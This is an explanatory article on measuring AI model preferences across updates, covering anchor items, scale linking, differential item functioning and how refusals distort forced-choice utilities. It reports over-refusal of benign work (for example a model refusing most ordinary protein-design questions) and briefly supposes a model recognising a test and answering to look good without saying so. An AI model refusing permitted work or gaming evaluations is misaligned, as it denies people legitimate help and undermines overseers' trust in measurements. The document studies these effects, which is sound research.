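# Anchor-item drift and differential item functioning across AI model updates

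## How forced choices become a preference scale, and what anchors do

Anchor-item drift can distort comparisons between measurements taken at different times. An exam board that wants to know whether this year's pupils did better than last year's will repeat some old questions, called anchors, in the new paper. It treats the anchors as equally hard in both years and judges everything else against them. If an anchor has become easier, perhaps because a newspaper printed the answer, the whole comparison shifts, including the results on questions that did not change. In psychometrics, the statistics of educational and psychological testing, the general term for this fault is differential item functioning (DIF), which means that an item behaves differently in two groups that are equal on the trait the test measures.

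Researchers estimate an AI model's preferences by asking it to choose between two options, and repeating this thousands of times with different pairs. From the choices they compute a number for each option, called its utility. Utilities only summarize choices, so a larger gap between two utilities means more one-sided choices between those options. An update produces a new version of the model with a new set of utilities. To measure how preferences changed, researchers must align the two scales before subtracting the old utilities from the new ones. The natural way to do this is to assume that certain options, called anchors, have the same utility for both versions. The options whose change the researchers want to estimate are called targets.

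No published study appears to have tested preference anchors for drift across versions of a model. The statistical methods come mostly from tests of people, and the choice experiments come from AI research, which has mostly compared different models.

### The choice experiment

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) set out the protocol that much of the later work copies. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes (called "items" in testing), from "You receive a kayak" to "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". In each prompt, they showed a model two outcomes as Option A and Option B, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and told it to answer with only "A" or "B". This is a forced choice because the model isn't given the option to abstain.

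A single answer per pair would be a poor guide, because models do not always answer the same way twice and often lean towards one of the two letters. The researchers therefore asked about each pair in both orders and drew ten answers in each order. They used temperature 1, a setting at which the model samples its answer from its own probabilities and does not always return the likeliest one. The result for each pair is how often the model chose each option across the twenty answers, for example the kayak in 13 of 20.

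Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 possible pairs, too many to put to a model twenty times each. Mazeika and colleagues queried 8,965. An algorithm starts from a random set of pairs, fits provisional utilities, and then picks more pairs whose outcomes have similar provisional utilities and have been compared few times so far. This reduces the number of queries used on pairs that the model always decides the same way, which add little information, but it also means that two versions of a model will usually face different sets of pairs.

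The results cover models from early 2025 and earlier. GPT-4o, one of the stronger models in the study, favoured one option 90.3% of the time on the average pair, and its fitted utilities predicted the favoured option in 92.0% of pairs left out of the fit. Mazeika and colleagues ran the same fit on a simulated model that answers at random, and the corresponding figures were 58.7% and 50.3%. The 58.7% is about what chance should produce, because twenty tosses of a fair coin land on average 8.8 percentage points away from an even split. Among the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x.

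The protocol has continued to work well on newer models. Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, gave GPT-5.1 all 10,296 pairs of 144 classroom scenarios, ten times each, and reported 99.78% transitivity and 92.79% accuracy. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) refitted the same kind of model for 28 combinations of AI model and topic, and every fit exceeded 85% accuracy on held-out pairs. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses two versions of nearly the same prompt, one that requires a bare letter and one that lets the model reason first.

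These accuracy figures support the order of the fitted utilities much more strongly than the distances between them. Mazeika and colleagues count a prediction as right when the fitted utilities pick the option the model chose more often, so every gap could be wrong by half and the fit could still score well. A claim that an option's utility rose by half a unit between versions depends on the size of those gaps.

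### From frequencies to utilities

Two formulas dominate the step from frequencies to numbers, and both are much older than language models. The simpler is the Bradley-Terry model. If u_i and u_j are the utilities of options i and j, the probability of choosing i over j is

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_i − u_j)))

If one option is at +0.5 and the other is at 0, the probability of choosing the first is 1/(1 + exp(−0.5)), which is about 1/1.607, or 62%. The formula can also be reversed to calculate the gap from a frequency. If the first option is chosen 62% of the time, the odds are 0.62 to 0.38, and their natural logarithm is about 0.5. The unit on this scale is therefore the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing one option over the other. With a gap of 1 logit, the higher option is chosen 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3, 95%.

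Mazeika and colleagues used the other formula, Thurstone's. It treats an option's utility as slightly different on every occasion: each time the option comes up, the model draws a value from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and the option with the higher draw wins. The probability is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take means of 0.5 and 0 again, with both variances equal to 1. The fraction is 0.5/1.414, or 0.354, and Φ of that is 64%. Now leave the means alone and cut both variances to 0.25. The fraction doubles to 0.707 and the probability rises to 76%. The same half-unit gap in means can describe a mild lean or a fairly firm one, depending on the noise around it. With a mean and a variance for every outcome, the fit has 1,000 parameters for 500 outcomes, where Bradley-Terry would need 500.

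*Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025), which concerns human judgments of things like loudness, describes the two statistical models as the logistic and probit cases of one family. The choice between them matters little for most purposes here. Both assume that one scale is enough to represent each AI version's preferences, which *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) disputes. If an AI model switches between several rankings, an option's single utility is an average over them, and an update could change how often each ranking applies without changing the rankings themselves. The single scale is an approximation, but it still seems a reasonable place to start because it predicts well which option wins.

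### The arbitrary zero and the borrowed unit

Both formulas use only differences between utilities. Adding 7 to every utility in a Bradley-Terry fit leaves each u_i − u_j unchanged, along with every predicted probability, so the two sets of numbers fit any data equally well. The software or the analyst sets the origin of the scale, separately for each version. If an option sits at +0.5 in the old version's fit and at +2 in the new one's, those two numbers alone don't show whether the model's preference for it has grown.

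It is less obvious that the data leave the unit of the scale undetermined. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) proves the general result for logistic models of this kind, in which the log-odds of a choice equal a sensitivity α times the difference in utility. Adding a constant to every utility doesn't affect choices, and multiplying every utility by c has the same effect as multiplying α by c. The data therefore determine only the product of sensitivity and utility differences. An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit implicitly sets α to 1, so the fitted utilities absorb any difference in sensitivity. The Thurstone model has the same freedom, which *Moment estimation in paired comparison models with a growing number of subjects* (2025) removes by setting σ to 1.

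In practice, then, the unit depends on a version's decisiveness, meaning how one-sided its choices are overall. If an update makes a model twice as sensitive to every difference and changes nothing else, every gap in its fitted utilities doubles. An option that stood 0.5 above the average now stands 1.0 above it, and wins against an average option 73% of the time instead of 62%. An analyst who compares the two fits directly will report a rise of half a logit for this option, and an equal fall for an option that started 0.5 below the average.

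This is probably the normal case. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more decisive. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models from ten providers choose between tasks and then start the one they chose. Strength of preference, measured as the average distance of the fitted win probabilities from 50%, rose with the models' general capability. Neither study followed one model through its updates. But updates are usually meant to make models more capable, so the unit of the scale probably changes too.

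### What anchors do

Linking means putting two separately estimated scales on a common origin and unit. It works like converting between Fahrenheit and Celsius, where two known temperatures, such as the freezing and boiling points of water, are enough to fix the conversion for all others. Anchors take the place of the known temperatures.

Suppose three anchors have utilities of −1, 0 and +1 in the old version, and a target has a utility of +0.5. The fit for the new version puts the anchors at 3, 5 and 7 and the target at 6. The anchors are twice as far apart in the new fit, so the analyst halves every new utility, which moves the anchors to 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. They are still 2.5 too high, so the analyst subtracts 2.5 from every utility. This returns the anchors to −1, 0 and +1 and puts the target at 6/2 − 2.5 = +0.5. The preference shift, defined as the change in the target's utility after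 linking, is therefore zero, although the raw difference was 5.5. If the analyst had corrected the origin but not the unit, the calculated shift would have been +0.5, all of it due to the change in decisiveness.

Whether to correct the unit depends on the question. Scaling seems right for judging whether the target moved relative to everything else. But the model in this example does choose the target over the middle anchor more often than before, and someone who cares about that particular choice may not want the change scaled away. Scaling also needs anchors that are spread out, since anchors clustered at one point fix the origin but can't determine the unit.

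All of this depends on the anchors having the same true utility in both versions, which the calculation assumes but does not test. Mazeika and colleagues raise a related concern in their limitations section. Their prompts describe changes to the world without specifying its current state, so each model assumes its own starting point. A model that already believes cancer has been cured, for example, may assign little utility to the news that it has. They conclude that utilities from different models are "not perfectly comparable", but report little distortion in practice. The same concern should apply to two versions of one model, particularly when the newer one was trained on more recent text.

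### Centring makes every item an anchor

Many analyses never mention anchors but often use them anyway. Most commonly, they centre each version's utilities by subtracting the average, so that the utilities sum to zero, and then compare the versions. This fixes the origin by assuming that the average utility of all the items is the same in both versions, which amounts to treating every item as an anchor, including the targets.

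If d_i is the true change in item i's utility and D is the average of these changes over all the items, then the apparent change in item i after centring is d_i − D. For example, if one of eleven items rises by 1.1 logits and the other ten stay where they are, the average change is 0.1, so the centred comparison shows the first item rising by 1.0 and each of the others falling by 0.1. A single change like this hardly matters with 500 items, but movement in one direction across a large share of the items matters just as much with 500 as with eleven.

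Fitting software can centre the utilities even if the analyst doesn't specify it. Wang and colleagues fit their Bradley-Terry model with a penalty on the squared size of the utilities, a standard way to keep estimates finite when one option always wins. Adding a constant to every utility doesn't change the fit to the data, but it does change the penalty, which is smallest when the utilities average zero, so the fitted utilities are centred. This is harmless within one model as long as readers remember that zero is the average of the items. When Wang and colleagues report strongly negative scores for questions that call for an ethical judgement, the scores are negative relative to the average of 200 particular questions, 20 of which came from a category that nearly every model liked best.

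Other conventions use different anchors, also implicitly. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* fixes the lowest utility at 0 and the highest at 1. If that rule were applied to two model versions, the two endpoint outcomes would be the only anchors and would fix both the origin and the unit. Setting one reference option to zero makes that option the only anchor for the origin.

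Some comparisons avoid the problem. In their robustness checks, Mazeika and colleagues "aligned the mean utility values" from different wordings of the prompt and then computed Pearson correlations between them. The alignment could not have affected those correlations, because a Pearson correlation doesn't depend on the origin or unit of either scale. Their measure of how far the utilities of similarly capable models spread apart is a standard deviation taken item by item, so differences in origin or unit can change it.

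### Differential item functioning, for people and for versions

In an ordinary test, an item shows DIF when people with the same level of the trait have different chances of answering it correctly depending on which group they belong to. If θ is the level of the trait, this means P(correct | θ, group 1) differs from P(correct | θ, group 2) for at least some values of θ. Matching on θ separates DIF from real differences in the trait between groups. If one school does worse than another on a fractions question because its pupils are generally weaker at arithmetic, the question is working as it should. If pupils of equal arithmetic ability do worse on it in one school because the question is about cricket and nobody there plays, the question has DIF.

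DIF is uniform when the gap between the groups, measured in logits, is the same at every level of the trait. It is non-uniform when the gap varies with the trait. The gap can change sign, so that an item favours one group among weak pupils and the other among strong ones.

Applying this to two versions of a model takes some care, because each version is a single respondent and there is no crowd of pupils to match. The Rasch model, the simplest in modern test theory, gives the probability that a person of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly as 1/(1 + exp(−(θ − b))). This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a person on one side and a question on the other. In a forced choice both sides are options, so the opponent can take the place of the person. An anchor has DIF between versions, or has drifted, when its chance of beating an opponent of a given utility on the linked scale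 differs between the old and new versions.

Uniform drift is then a change in the anchor's utility. If the anchor's utility falls by 3 logits, its log-odds of being chosen fall by 3 against every opponent. Its probability of being chosen falls by different amounts, from 50% to 5% against an opponent that was its equal and from 12% to under 1% against one that was already 2 logits stronger.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* gives a formula that can describe non-uniform drift, although the paper uses it for another purpose. In this formula, a model picks either option with equal probability on a fraction α of trials and follows Bradley-Terry on the rest, so an item's chance of winning is α/2 + (1 − α) times its Bradley-Terry probability. Suppose that after an update, choices involving one anchor follow this formula with α at 0.4, while all other choices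 still follow Bradley-Terry. Against an opponent 2 logits stronger, the anchor's win rate rises from 12% to 27%, a gain of about 1 logit. Against an opponent 2 logits weaker, it loses about 1 logit, and against an equal opponent nothing changes. No single utility describes this anchor any more, so its fitted value depends on which opponents it was compared with. An adaptive procedure for choosing pairs may well give it different opponents in each version.

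Applying DIF analysis to model versions instead of pupils is harder in two ways. First, the procedure is circular, because matching opponents by utility requires a linked scale, linking requires anchors that have not drifted, and checking for drift requires matched opponents. Test developers know this problem well and have ways to work around it. The second difficulty is specific to preferences, because an option's utility is itself under study, whereas an exam question is a tool for measuring something else. An anchor may have drifted because its prompt stopped working properly or because the model has come to value the option less, and DIF statistics do not distinguish between these cases.

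### Ten anchors and one target

For example, a researcher might have ten anchors, whose utilities in the old version average 0, and one target at +0.5 logits. The model chooses the target over an anchor of average utility 62% of the time. In the new version, the true utilities of the target and eight of the anchors are unchanged, and the model is exactly as decisive as before, so only the scale's origin is in question. The other two anchors have fallen by 3 logits each, for instance because safety training now makes the model refuse or avoid them. The researcher does not know this and links the versions on the average of all ten anchors.

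A fall of 3 logits is large but plausible. Wang and colleagues report utilities on the Elo scale used in chess, where 1 logit is about 174 points. They found that a model's most and least favoured types of question are typically more than 600 points apart, or about 3.5 logits, so each of the two anchors has dropped by most of that gap. If one of them was at 0 before, the model now picks the target over it 97% of the time.

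The example also stipulates that two anchors moved while the other eight and the target did not. A researcher could not learn this from the choices, because they depend only on the differences between items. The new version's answers would look exactly the same if the two anchors had stayed where they were and the other eight and the target had all risen by 3 logits. With real data, it would be natural to assume that only the two anchors moved, but researchers would have to defend that assumption.

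## How a model update changes what an anchor prompt measures

The two anchors in the example may have fallen by 3 logits because the model's preference for them weakened, but an update can produce the same fall in other ways. It can make the model refuse the prompt, claim to be neutral, or default to a different letter when it has no preference. It can also give the model more information about the option or change how the model arrives at an answer. Most of the evidence for these changes comes from safety tests, opinion surveys and comparisons between different models. This evidence shows how an update can affect a prompt, but it is less informative about how often preference anchors are affected.

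### The option, the pairing and the format

Drift can sit in three different places, which a small extension of the Bradley-Terry formula makes exact. When option i carries the letter A and option j the letter B,

log-odds of choosing i = u_i − u_j + p_ij + b

where p_ij is anything peculiar to this pair of options and b is the model's lean towards the letter A. An ordinary fit assumes that p_ij is zero, and researchers ask each pair in both orders so that b largely cancels.

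Drift in the option changes u_i. For example, a prompt might offer "You receive a hunting rifle" as Option A and "You receive a kayak" as Option B. If safety training makes the model avoid anything to do with weapons, u_i for the rifle falls by the same amount relative to the kayak, a desk lamp, a concert ticket and every other option in the set.

Drift in the pairing changes p_ij and nothing else. A new version may readily compare either "Ten pensioners receive new hips" or "Ten children receive hearing aids" with a kayak, but refuse to compare them with each other because that would mean ranking old people against children. In a large study, one such pair has little influence on either outcome's utility. Mazeika and colleagues, for example, put each outcome into about 36 pairs on average. But with ten anchors and one target, each option is compared with only ten others, so a single pairing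 supplies a tenth of the evidence about it.

Drift in how a model handles the response format affects every pair of options, whatever they describe. Suppose a prompt offers "You receive a bicycle" against "You receive a guitar" and asks for only "A" or "B". The new version might respond with a paragraph on the merits of both, or lean towards the label B where the old version leaned towards A.

### Safety training turns the prompt into a refusal trigger

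Models trained to decline harmful requests also decline some harmless requests that resemble them. XSTest, the first benchmark for this over-refusal, used 250 safe prompts that looked unsafe, and OR-Bench later used 80,000. Both are now mostly of historical interest. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran prompts from ten public collections on six current models in August 2026 and found the classic over-refusal sets close to saturated, so they can no longer show much change between versions.

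Harder prompts can still show differences between model versions. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 141 questions about protein design to three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, five times each. A third of the questions concerned ordinary human proteins with no biosecurity flag. Opus 4.5 refused 32.9% of attempts on these benign questions, Opus 4.6 33.3%, and Opus 4.7 76.6%. Taking the majority of the five answers to each question, Opus 4.7 refused 23 questions that Opus 4.6 had answered, and answered none that Opus 4.6 had refused.

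The update from 4.5 to 4.6 changed almost nothing and the next one changed a great deal, so stability over one update is weak evidence of stability over the following one. All 23 changes were also toward more refusals. A large set of anchors would average out much of the error if they drifted up and down at random, but not if refusals only increase. Refusals also clustered by subject. Across the four Anthropic models in the study, refusal rates for benign questions ranged from 10.1% for predicting a protein's structure to 100% for improving its stability, so anchors on related subjects could easily drift together.

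The trigger can also be a combination of features. For proteins from moderately dangerous organisms, the same four models refused every design task but only 35% of requests to write analysis scripts. Neither the organism nor the type of task explains this alone. Two options in a forced choice could interact in a similar way, although nobody seems to have measured this.

Updates don't always increase refusals. Jordan also asked models for a single negative verdict on a class of institutions, with the instruction to "just give your one pick", which is fairly close to a forced choice. Opus 4.8 complied with 3.7% of these requests and the newer Opus 5 with 29.3%, even though Jordan had kept only questions that Opus 5 refused at least once in screening. Older comparisons are also mixed. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports fewer refusals from newer GPT and Claude models and slightly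 more from a newer Qwen model. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), false refusals fell in later Llama and Qwen models but rose from Gemma to Gemma 2. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that over-refusal rose only from 6.62% in Llama-2-7B to 8.61% in Llama-3.1-8B on one test set. An analyst correcting for refusals therefore can't assume that an update raised or lowered them.

This cause can affect forced-choice data in two ways. If the model declines to answer, pairs containing the anchor have missing answers, and the anchor's utility depends on how the analyst scores them. If the model answers but consistently picks the other option over the anchor, no data are missing and the anchor loses more often, just as it would if the model's preference for it had fallen.

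### The model learns to claim neutrality

Developers also train models to avoid taking sides. The clearest measurement of an update doing this dates from 2023, when *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* put 1,506 multiple-choice questions from public opinion polls to two versions of GPT-4. The March 2023 version answered 97.6% of them and the June version 22.1%. When asked whether the United States would become less important in the world, the March version gave an opinion, while the June version said the question was subjective and that, as an AI, it had no personal opinions. GPT-3.5 still answered nearly all the questions, but 27% of its answers changed between March and June, compared with 2.8% and 7.0% when the researchers ran the same version twice.

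Recent models still give neutral answers when the format allows them. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, two at a time, and accepted "equal preference" and "depends" as answers. The share of neutral answers ranged from 48.2% to 100%. On concrete dilemmas, Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 still mostly chose a side, while variants of Mistral-3-8B were neutral nearly every time. The study compared different models and did not follow any of them through an update. But because so much depends on the developer's training, a new round of training could plausibly change a model's share of neutral answers substantially.

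Removing the neutral answers from a prompt forces the model to choose even when it has no preference. Mahajan and colleagues compared each model's ranking of the 16 values with the ranking implied by its forced choices in the dilemmas. For Llama-3.1-405B, the rank correlation was about 0.2 when the model also had to choose between values in the direct comparisons, and about 0.7 when it could answer neutrally there and the researchers dropped those answers. Its forced answers to the pairs it would have called neutral seem to have been mostly noise. But when the researchers allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas as well, many models made so few real choices that the correlation fell to around zero or below.

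Psychological questionnaires show the same problem. *AIPsychoBench* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gave six models 777 items from scales designed for people, and on average only 70.12% of the responses were valid. Most of the rest were neutral or objected that an AI can't do things like attend parties. A short instruction to respond as a person taking a psychological test raised the average to 90.40%, but it helped some models much more than others. Valid responses rose from 56.52% to 97.70% for GPT-4 and from 63.71% to 92.22% for GPT-4o, so the newer model gave more valid answers without the instruction but fewer with it. A prompt that gets valid answers from an old version may help the new version less.

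Not every study finds this. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, asked about tendencies that models actually have, such as adding disclaimers, and required answers in JSON, a structured data format. Every model refused less than 0.1% of the time. That is encouraging, but the models answered on a five-point scale, where they could stay neutral by choosing the midpoint, an option that a forced-choice question doesn't offer.

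When a model is forced to choose between options it is neutral about, their win rates move towards 50%. If a new version picks at random in half the presentations of a pair, an option that used to win 90% of the time wins 70%, and the gap shrinks from 2.2 logits to 0.85. An option that used to win 99% of the time wins 74.5%, and its gap shrinks from 4.6 logits to 1.07. The first gap keeps 39% of its size and the second only 23%, so rescaling the logits can't undo the change, even when the model becomes equally neutral about everything. When it becomes neutral only about certain anchors, the strong ones among them appear to fall and the weak ones appear to rise.

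### The letter that stands for indifference changes

Mazeika and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o sometimes picked "A" whichever option came first. Given $3,000 or a car, it answered "A" in both orders. It chose the money in both orders when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car in both when they lowered it to $1,000. They concluded that always picking "A" is how the model expresses indifference when the prompt doesn't let it say so. As further evidence, they showed that utilities fitted to the average of both orders predicted held-out choices markedly better across many models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B" in its low-confidence pairs.

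*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also found that position mostly affected choices between options of similar utility. Both findings would also fit a tendency to pick one letter that shows only when nothing stronger outweighs it. Either explanation has the same consequences for anchors.

Suppose the old version picks "A" when it is indifferent and the new version picks "B". If a researcher always lists the $3,000 first and the car second, the money will win every time in the old version and lose every time in the new one, although both versions are indifferent. Listing the options in random order reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the money happens to come first in 12 of 20 queries, it wins 60% of the time in the old version and 40% in the new one. If the researcher uses each order in exactly ten queries, the money wins 50% of the time in both versions.

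If an update strengthens a model's lean towards one answer letter, the new version looks less decisive than it is, even when the order of the options is balanced. Suppose two options are 1 logit apart. With no lean towards either letter, the better option wins 73% of the time. With a lean of 2 logits towards "A", it wins 95% of the time when listed first and 27% when listed second. The average is 61%, so a fit would estimate the gap as 0.45 logits. A lean of 2 logits towards "B" gives the same average. Scoring rules can have a similar effect. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) counts a pair as a tie when its two orders disagree, which pulls the scores of letter-sensitive models towards 50% and widens their error margins.

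There is decent evidence that related models differ in which answer position or letter they favour. *SCOPE* (2025) found that on questions with four possible answers, Gemini 1.5 Flash favoured the first and Gemini 1.5 Pro the last. *GYROval* (2026) reviews this literature and concludes that the bias is mainly toward particular letters and is specific to the individual model more than to its family, so a new version may not inherit it. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed 27 runs in which models chose between two texts, and found that the rate of choosing the first text ranged from 0.109 to 0.923. One GPT-3.5 comparison, run twice on the same day, gave 0.11 and 0.49. These are mostly older models, and Mazeika and colleagues found order effects rarer in larger ones, but the GPT-3.5 result suggests that the bias can change without a model update.

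### New knowledge changes what an outcome implies

An update usually adds more recent training text, and often more text about obscure things. The anchor's wording stays the same while the thing it describes changes. If an anchor offers 100 shares in a named company and the company goes bankrupt between the two training runs, the new version has good reason to value the shares less, even if it values money as much as before.

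The best evidence that a model's knowledge affects its forced choices comes from films. In *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, Jee and Shaw (2026) had eight models choose between pairs from a list of 200 films. The small GPT-5.4 Nano preferred critically acclaimed but little-seen films to box-office hits 70.3% of the time, and the full-sized GPT-5.4 did so 87.8% of the time. When the acclaimed films were also popular, Nano preferred them to the same hits 89.5% of the time and the full-sized model 90.2%. Only the little-seen films gained much, as one would expect if the larger model simply knew more about them. Mistral's two models showed the same pattern. But in the Anthropic and Alibaba models the famous films gained too, so knowledge can't be the whole explanation. Across all eight models, films with more audience votes on IMDb also scored somewhat higher when Jee and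 Shaw held age, ratings and acclaim constant. The number of votes is a rough measure of how much people write about a film.

These comparisons are between small and large models sold at the same time, so they only approximate a comparison of old and new versions. If the explanation also holds for updates, new knowledge shifts the affected option in every pair without changing the response format. The analyst would see no refusals or strange answers to signal a problem.

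### The answer comes about in a different way

An update can also change how a model produces its answers without changing its preferences, for example by changing whether it reasons first. The 2023 study of ChatGPT prompted GPT-4 to work step by step when judging whether a number was prime. The March version did, and its responses averaged 638 characters. The June version mostly replied with only "Yes" or "No", averaging 4 characters, and the step-by-step instruction, which had raised accuracy by 24.4 percentage points in March, no longer helped. An anchor prompt that relies on the model reasoning first could lose its effect in the same way. The opposite change is more likely today, since newer versions may reason by default. The reasoning prompt in *Incoherent Values?* also changes the answer format from "A" to "Answer: A", so an analyst who compares a version run this way with an older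 one that gave only a letter is changing both the reasoning and the format.

Small changes in format can badly distort automatic scoring. The ChatGPT study also tested GPT-4 on programming problems, and the share of its answers that ran as submitted fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around the code. With the marks removed, 70% of the June version's solutions were correct, up from 52% for the earlier version. A script that accepts only "A" would similarly reject a new version's "Option A" in every pair.

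The response to a prompt also depends on the text around it, part of which the developer controls. Weidener and colleagues tried four alternative system prompts, the standing instructions that precede the user's question, on five models and a subset of their questions. Refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points for the Anthropic models, but by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the others. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) asked several models to rate the reliability of a pseudo-scientific claim about human populations. One refused in all fifteen runs, but the same version gave a score of 25 every time through the API, the interface for programmers. Weidener and colleagues likewise attribute the refusals they measured to the whole route by which users reach the model, including filters, and not to the trained model alone.

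An anchor can drift even when no new version has been announced. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Eight of the nine model names in Jordan's experiment were also names that the provider can point at a new version without notice.

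An update may also change how a model interprets the question. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) found that prompts with essentially identical instructions could strengthen or weaken particular biases in pairwise choices, usually for no obvious reason. When Jee and Shaw asked which film a model preferred, liked more, or found closer to its taste, the rankings had average correlations of 0.84 to 0.88. When they asked which film it would recommend to a general audience, the correlation with those rankings was only about 0.3. If an update led a model to treat "Which do you prefer?" as a request for advice, the rankings of a whole set of anchors could change. Each option would move by a different amount, so the data would look like drift in many separate options even though the cause was the question format.

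Recognizing a test could have a similar effect. Contreras cites earlier work in which models gave socially desirable answers to questionnaires, and more capable models did so more. A newer version might therefore recognize a list of forced choices as an evaluation and pick the answers that make it look best, possibly without saying so in its written reasoning. Answers to anchors with moral content would then shift, while answers to anchors about kayaks and desk lamps would not. This seems plausible for current models, but none of the studies described here tested it on preference anchors.

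## What each way of scoring a refused anchor does to the estimate

A model can respond to a forced choice by picking A, picking B, or refusing. The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone formulas cover only the first two, so an analyst has to decide how to handle refusals before fitting utilities. This decision can move an anchor's estimate by more than a logit even if the model's preference hasn't changed.

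Suppose the old version chose the hunting rifle over the kayak 70% of the time, a gap of 0.85 logits, and never refused. The new version would still choose the rifle 70% of the time if it answered every prompt, but it refuses in 60% of the cases where it would have chosen the rifle and in 10% of the cases where it would have chosen the kayak. In 100 prompts, it refuses 42 of the 70 where it would have chosen the rifle and 3 of the 30 where it would have chosen the kayak. The analyst therefore sees 28 rifles, 27 kayaks and 45 refusals.

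### The same hundred responses under different rules

If the analyst drops the refusals, the rifle wins 28 of 55 choices, or 51%. Its log-odds are about 0.04, so it appears to have fallen by 0.81 logits.

Asking again until the model answers gives the same result. If each attempt is a fresh draw, the rifle wins 28% of prompts on the first attempt, 28% of the remaining 45% on the second, and so on, which adds up to 0.28/0.55, or 51% again. This takes about 1.8 queries per answer. Rewording the prompt for the retry could change the result, but the model would then be answering a different question.

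Scoring each refusal as half a choice for each option puts the rifle at 50.5% (28% + 22.5%), an apparent fall of 0.83 logits. Counting each refusal as a choice against the rifle, on the theory that the model is avoiding it, puts the rifle at 28%, an apparent fall of 1.79 logits.

The rules differ even more when the rifle is paired with other opponents. The table keeps the same two refusal rates and varies how often the model would really choose the rifle.

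| True chance of choosing the rifle | Share refused | Error if dropped or asked again (logits) | Error if scored half each (logits) | Error if counted against the rifle (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 57.5% | −0.81 | −2.25 | −3.43 |
| 70% | 45% | −0.81 | −0.83 | −1.79 |
| 30% | 25% | −0.81 | −0.28 | −1.15 |
| 5% | 12.5% | −0.81 | +0.54 | −0.95 |

Dropping refusals always lowers the rifle's estimated utility by 0.81 logits (ln(0.4/0.9) = −0.81), because refusals leave 40% of its wins and 90% of its opponents' wins. The remaining choices still fit Bradley-Terry perfectly, so a good fit doesn't show that the estimate is unbiased. Counting each refusal as half a win for each item pulls every win rate towards 50%, and the size and sign of the resulting error depend on the opponent.

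Half-scoring can also make the estimates look too precise. *The Bayesian Spatial Bradley–Terry Model* (2020) compared ways of handling ties in human judgments of which areas of a Tanzanian city were more deprived. Scoring a tie as half a win gave broadly similar estimates to picking a winner at random, but considerably smaller variances.

### What preference studies do with refusals

Several recent studies drop refusals. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* ranks people, companies and countries by the forced choices of models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, and discards refusals and unreadable replies before its Bradley-Terry fit. It asks about each pair twice, once in each order. If a model refuses in only one order, the fit presumably uses the single remaining answer, and any bias towards one answer letter no longer cancels out.

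Refusals that depend on the order of the options can bias the estimate even with more queries per pair. Suppose a model is indifferent between a rifle and another option but leans towards whichever is listed first, as option A, by 1 logit. It refuses 60% of the prompts that list the rifle first and none that list it second. Pooling the remaining answers gives the rifle a win rate of 40%. Calculating the win rate separately for each order and then averaging gives the correct 50%.

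The dashboard's downloadable files label each pair A, B or "tie", where a tie can mean a refusal or an answer that changed when the order was swapped. Refitting the rankings from these labels with ties scored as half a win would apply a different rule from the dashboard's.

*GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values, also excludes refusals, and checks the result by filling each gap with the item's most common answer. That check would be unstable for the rifle, which is the most common answer by only 28 to 27. Filling the gaps gives the rifle 73%, but if one of those 28 answers had been for the other option, it would have 27%.

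*Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) uses half-scoring for the 3.5% of cases in which GPT-4o made no choice between a safe payment and a lottery. Removing these cases didn't change any of the findings. However, 3.5% of responses can't move the overall choice rate by more than 3.5 percentage points under any scoring rule, so we can infer little from this about an anchor that the model refuses 45% of the time.

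*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* instead instructs the model to return one option's identifier in a structured format. This should leave few refusals to score, but the model must choose even when it would have refused. If it picks at random in those cases, the rifle wins 50.5% of the time, as with half-scoring. If it always picks the kayak, the rifle wins 28%. The analyst can't tell which happened. Mazeika and colleagues don't appear to give a rule for refusals.

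Another approach is to remove a question for every model if any model refuses it. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, put European Social Survey questions to ten models, twenty times each, and kept only those that every model answered. This excluded 8 of 53 questions, mostly on controversial topics or specific institutions. But Claude Opus 4.7 still refused 11.8% of attempts at the remaining questions, down from 20.8% overall. Applying this rule to anchors would remove the most sensitive ones and leave some of the error in the rest.

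Using the same rule for both versions cancels the error only if the refusal rates also stay the same. Wightman and colleagues found that refusals rose from 8.5% to 20.8% between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and fell from 12.2% to 4.6% between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. If refusals depended on the choice the model would otherwise have made, as they do for the rifle, a sensitive anchor would appear to fall in the first update and rise in the second.

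### When dropping is harmless

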